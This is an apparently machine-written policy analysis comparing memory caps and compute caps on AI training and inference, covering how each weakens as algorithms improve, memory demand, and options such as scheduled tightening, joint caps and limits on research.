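Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic can happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds for any number of users, while the arithmetic takes longer as users are added. Memory is therefore the bottleneck below about 870 users, and arithmetic is the bottleneck above that.

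Suppose a cap halves the rack's bandwidth. With B users, the memory traffic then takes 1,738 + B microseconds, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 3,480 users. At that point the rack's total output is back to its maximum of 667,000 tokens per second, though each user gets text at a quarter of the earlier speed. The operator has made up for the lost bandwidth by using more memory capacity, because the extra users need extra caches, which now take up 1.1 TB.

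If the rack also has a capacity limit of 1 TB, only about 1,590 users fit beside the weights, and total output drops to 72% of the maximum. The capacity limit alone would not have reduced output, since 870 users need less than 800 GB. Two caps together can therefore restrict an operator when neither would alone. These figures assume that chips run at their rated speeds. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, so memory is the bottleneck more often in practice.

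A cap on both memory and compute limits what developers gain from saving memory in training, because some memory-saving methods use extra compute. Recomputing all activations would use a quarter of the operations the cap allows, and halving a model's weights by training it on more text can take 1.8 times the compute. Developers could still do both, but they would have to give up some other training.

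Better algorithms still weaken both caps, but a training job stays blocked until it fits within both. Suppose a job needs eight times the memory and eight times the compute that the caps allow. At the rates in the three-year comparison, the compute cap would stop blocking the job after 1.9 years and the memory cap after 3.2 years, so the two caps together would block it for 3.2 years.

### Why memory caps might weaken faster, slower or equally fast

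A developer has more ways around a memory cap than around a compute cap. It can move bytes to other chips or cheaper memory, store them in fewer bits, or delete them and compute them again. A limit on the operations in a training run, by contrast, counts every operation wherever it happens. DeepSeek's 437-fold cut in cache per token shows how fast memory needs can fall, and MiniMax designed M4 to keep most of its cache on drives. But these are among the best results, and they cover only one part of memory, for long texts. The best results for compute are just as dramatic, with estimates of catch-up gains ranging from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

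A fixed memory cap may weaken more slowly than a fixed compute cap because each way of saving memory has limits. Weights are already down to about 4 bits each, a model can't store facts in arbitrarily few bits, and the training state per weight has barely shrunk since 2019. By contrast, estimates put gains in compute efficiency at about threefold a year for over a decade, though much of that may have depended on growing budgets.

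Training compute caps also don't limit one way of making a model more capable. *The Closing Window* points out that developers can get more out of a model by running it for longer, as reasoning models do. This takes no extra training compute, but each token the model generates while reasoning adds to the KV cache and requires another read from memory, so a memory cap would limit it. If reasoning continues to provide a large share of progress, training compute caps will weaken faster than the estimates for pretraining suggest.

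The two caps may also weaken together, because a smaller model with the same ability needs less memory and less compute, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does compared with V4-Pro. In that case, any difference in how fast the caps weaken depends mostly on how much text developers use to train the smaller model.

Existing theory about compute thresholds applies to both caps. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect lets everyone reach a higher level with the same resources. The paper's measure of efficiency combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, but only better algorithms weaken a cap on total operations or bytes, because cheaper hardware doesn't raise the cap.

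Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous abilities first, which gives society some time to prepare before others catch up. A strict cap on how much memory or compute anyone can use would shorten that time, because the biggest spenders couldn't get as far ahead. Everyone who can afford the permitted amount might then reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

Weakening more slowly doesn't make a memory cap the better tool for limiting training. A frontier run already uses far more chips than it needs to hold the training state, so a cap on memory capacity constrains it little from the start. A regulator can initially set a compute cap just below the level it wants to prevent, although that cap then weakens quickly.

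### Memory savings and the demand for memory

Shares in memory makers fell in March 2026, when TurboQuant was widely publicized. Investors who sold may have expected smaller caches to reduce memory sales. The opposite view is that savings raise demand, because cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. Economists call this effect rebound, or the Jevons paradox when it more than cancels the saving.

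Demand for memory has grown even during years of rapid memory savings. Epoch AI estimated the total HBM bandwidth of AI chips by multiplying the number of chips that five large designers shipped each quarter by each chip's bandwidth. Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and H200, so Epoch AI used public reports to model the shift from one to the other. Its summary gives a total of 70 million TB per second (range 68 to 75 million) for chips shipped since 2022, growing 4.1-fold a year (range 4.0 to 4.5).

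Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of chip makers' spending on AI chip components also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, and HBM prices jumped in early 2026. Memory makers moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, which contributed to an estimated 50% rise in the cost of ordinary memory in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

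Most of these figures predate TurboQuant's publicity, but the shortage continued after it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still reported that demand for the chips exceeded supply.

This growth doesn't prove that savings caused the demand, because models also became more useful and investors put far more money into data centres. The length of text that models accept is more direct evidence. Alderson argues in a blog post on KV caches that developers used most of the roughly 100-fold saving since 2017 for longer texts, which grew from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to a million, and only some of it to lower prices. Over the same period, the memory of a top data-centre chip grew 18-fold. The share price fall therefore looks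 like a poor forecast of demand for memory, even if nobody can calculate how much TurboQuant raised or lowered that demand.

Saving memory weakens a fixed memory cap even if demand for memory rebounds. Suppose a treaty allows a company 1,000 GB and each copy of an AI agent needs 100 GB, so the company can run ten copies. If each copy comes to need only 10 GB, the company can run 100. Demand rebounds if the company finds a use for all 100 and wants more. It is then as short of memory as it was before the saving, but it runs ten times as many copies under the same cap.

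Rising demand can still help a regulator in one way. Under a cap on a country's total memory, commercial users would bid up the price, making it harder for a poorly funded group to buy enough for a dangerous project. A government or a leading AI company, however, could pay the higher price. High prices would also give chip makers and their customers a stronger reason to lobby against the cap.

### Keeping a cap from weakening

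#### Tightening on a schedule

Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect compute needs to fall threefold a year, so the monitoring threshold would have to fall at the same rate. It would drop below one H100 after two and a half years.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of HBM. If a memory limit started there and fell threefold a year, it would reach the 32 GB of a high-end gaming card after 3.4 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

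The United States has tightened its chip thresholds before. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay below the 2022 limit on interconnect speed. In 2023, BIS dropped that limit, lowered its TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. It added controls on HBM in 2024. BIS made these changes in response to particular workarounds, so they show that a regulator can revise a threshold, but not that it can keep up with a steady trend.

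A schedule also lets buyers know when to stock up. Chinese companies bought 7 million of their roughly 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks in the month between the announcement of the 2024 control and its start. AI Frontiers therefore recommends giving almost no notice of new controls, whereas a schedule gives years of notice. Stockpiling wouldn't get around a cap on how much memory a company may own, but owners would then have to give up or register hardware they had bought legally.

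#### Indexing to measured efficiency

A regulator could instead measure each year how much the memory needed for a reference task has fallen, and lower the cap by the same factor. That avoids tightening the cap too much if progress slows, but it requires an accurate measurement. If the regulator estimates a yearly factor of 3 and the true factor is 5, the cap is 4.6 times too loose after three years.

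The true factor may also be secret. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, so an index based on published models would lag behind the methods they use. A regulator could require confidential reports, but companies would have a reason to understate their efficiency.

AI Frontiers suggests instead tying export controls to regular audits of the chips and tools that China can make in large quantities. The controls would stay focused on keeping China behind, but the audits wouldn't measure how much AI work each permitted chip can do.

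#### Counting more kinds of memory

A cap that included ordinary memory and drives would prevent developers from using offloading to get around it. It would also cover the memory in nearly every server, and most servers have nothing to do with AI. Three companies make almost all HBM, while ordinary memory and drives are spread across the world.

A narrower option is to limit the speed of the links over which AI chips fetch data from other memory, because a slow link makes offloading less useful. According to CSIS, manufacturers could get around the earlier US interconnect limit by understating a chip's interconnect speed or by selling it with a configurable speed that the buyer could raise later. A link limit would also slow ordinary sharding, which a regulator might welcome, but this would affect every large data centre.

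#### Capping memory and compute together

A joint cap prevents developers from choosing hardware that is strong in whatever a single cap would leave out. The H20 has an estimated one-sixth of the H200's processing power, so a compute cap that allowed 16 H200s would also allow 96 H20s. Those 96 chips would have five times the total memory bandwidth of the 16 H200s.

*The Closing Window* suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters to counter distributed training, in which a developer splits a large training run among many small sites. Each site could stay below a limit on processing power even if the whole run exceeded it. A memory limit would presumably help because each site usually needs a full copy of the training state. At 12 bytes per weight, 1,280 GB holds the state of a model with about 107 billion weights.

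The limit would have to include ordinary memory, because Yang and colleagues' offloading system can already train a model of that size with far less HBM. The limit also does little to stop people from running existing models. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the best open models at about 1 TB, which fits in a 1,280 GB cluster.

The main drawback of a joint cap is that it covers more legitimate users, such as researchers who need a lot of memory but little processing power. Inspectors also have to verify two quantities instead of one.

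#### Limiting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that weakens caps, for three reasons. Steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. A single invention can also bring years of progress with little warning, as the transformer did when it cut compute needs by an estimated factor of 7.2. And an approach other than deep learning might need far less hardware. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a long halt work.

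Their treaty would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops this idea, and argues that people with small secret clusters would want to use large monitored ones for their biggest runs, where inspectors could notice new methods. But the check works only on monitored chips. Running a model needs few chips, so inspectors could be confident about how models are run only if they monitored nearly all chips.

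Memory-saving research would be especially hard to police. Compressing an existing model's cache often requires no retraining, so inspectors would have no unusual training run to find. Much of this work is also ordinary engineering that makes phones and commercial services cheaper, and programmers publish it in open-source software. Regulators could at least enforce a ban on new pretraining methods at the large data centres where developers use them.

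Researchers at MIRI have differed on how necessary limits on algorithmic research are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes them as helpful but perhaps not necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. It also lists a milder measure, having developers instruct their AI models not to help accelerate AI research. *The Closing Window*, published a year later, concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

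If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, compute needs would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in 20 years, and no fixed threshold could last that long. But a cap on training might slow the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depend on large training runs, which a cap would prevent. This finding gives some support to the more optimistic view of compute caps, but much less to the same view of memory caps, because researchers can develop many memory-saving methods on a handful of chips.
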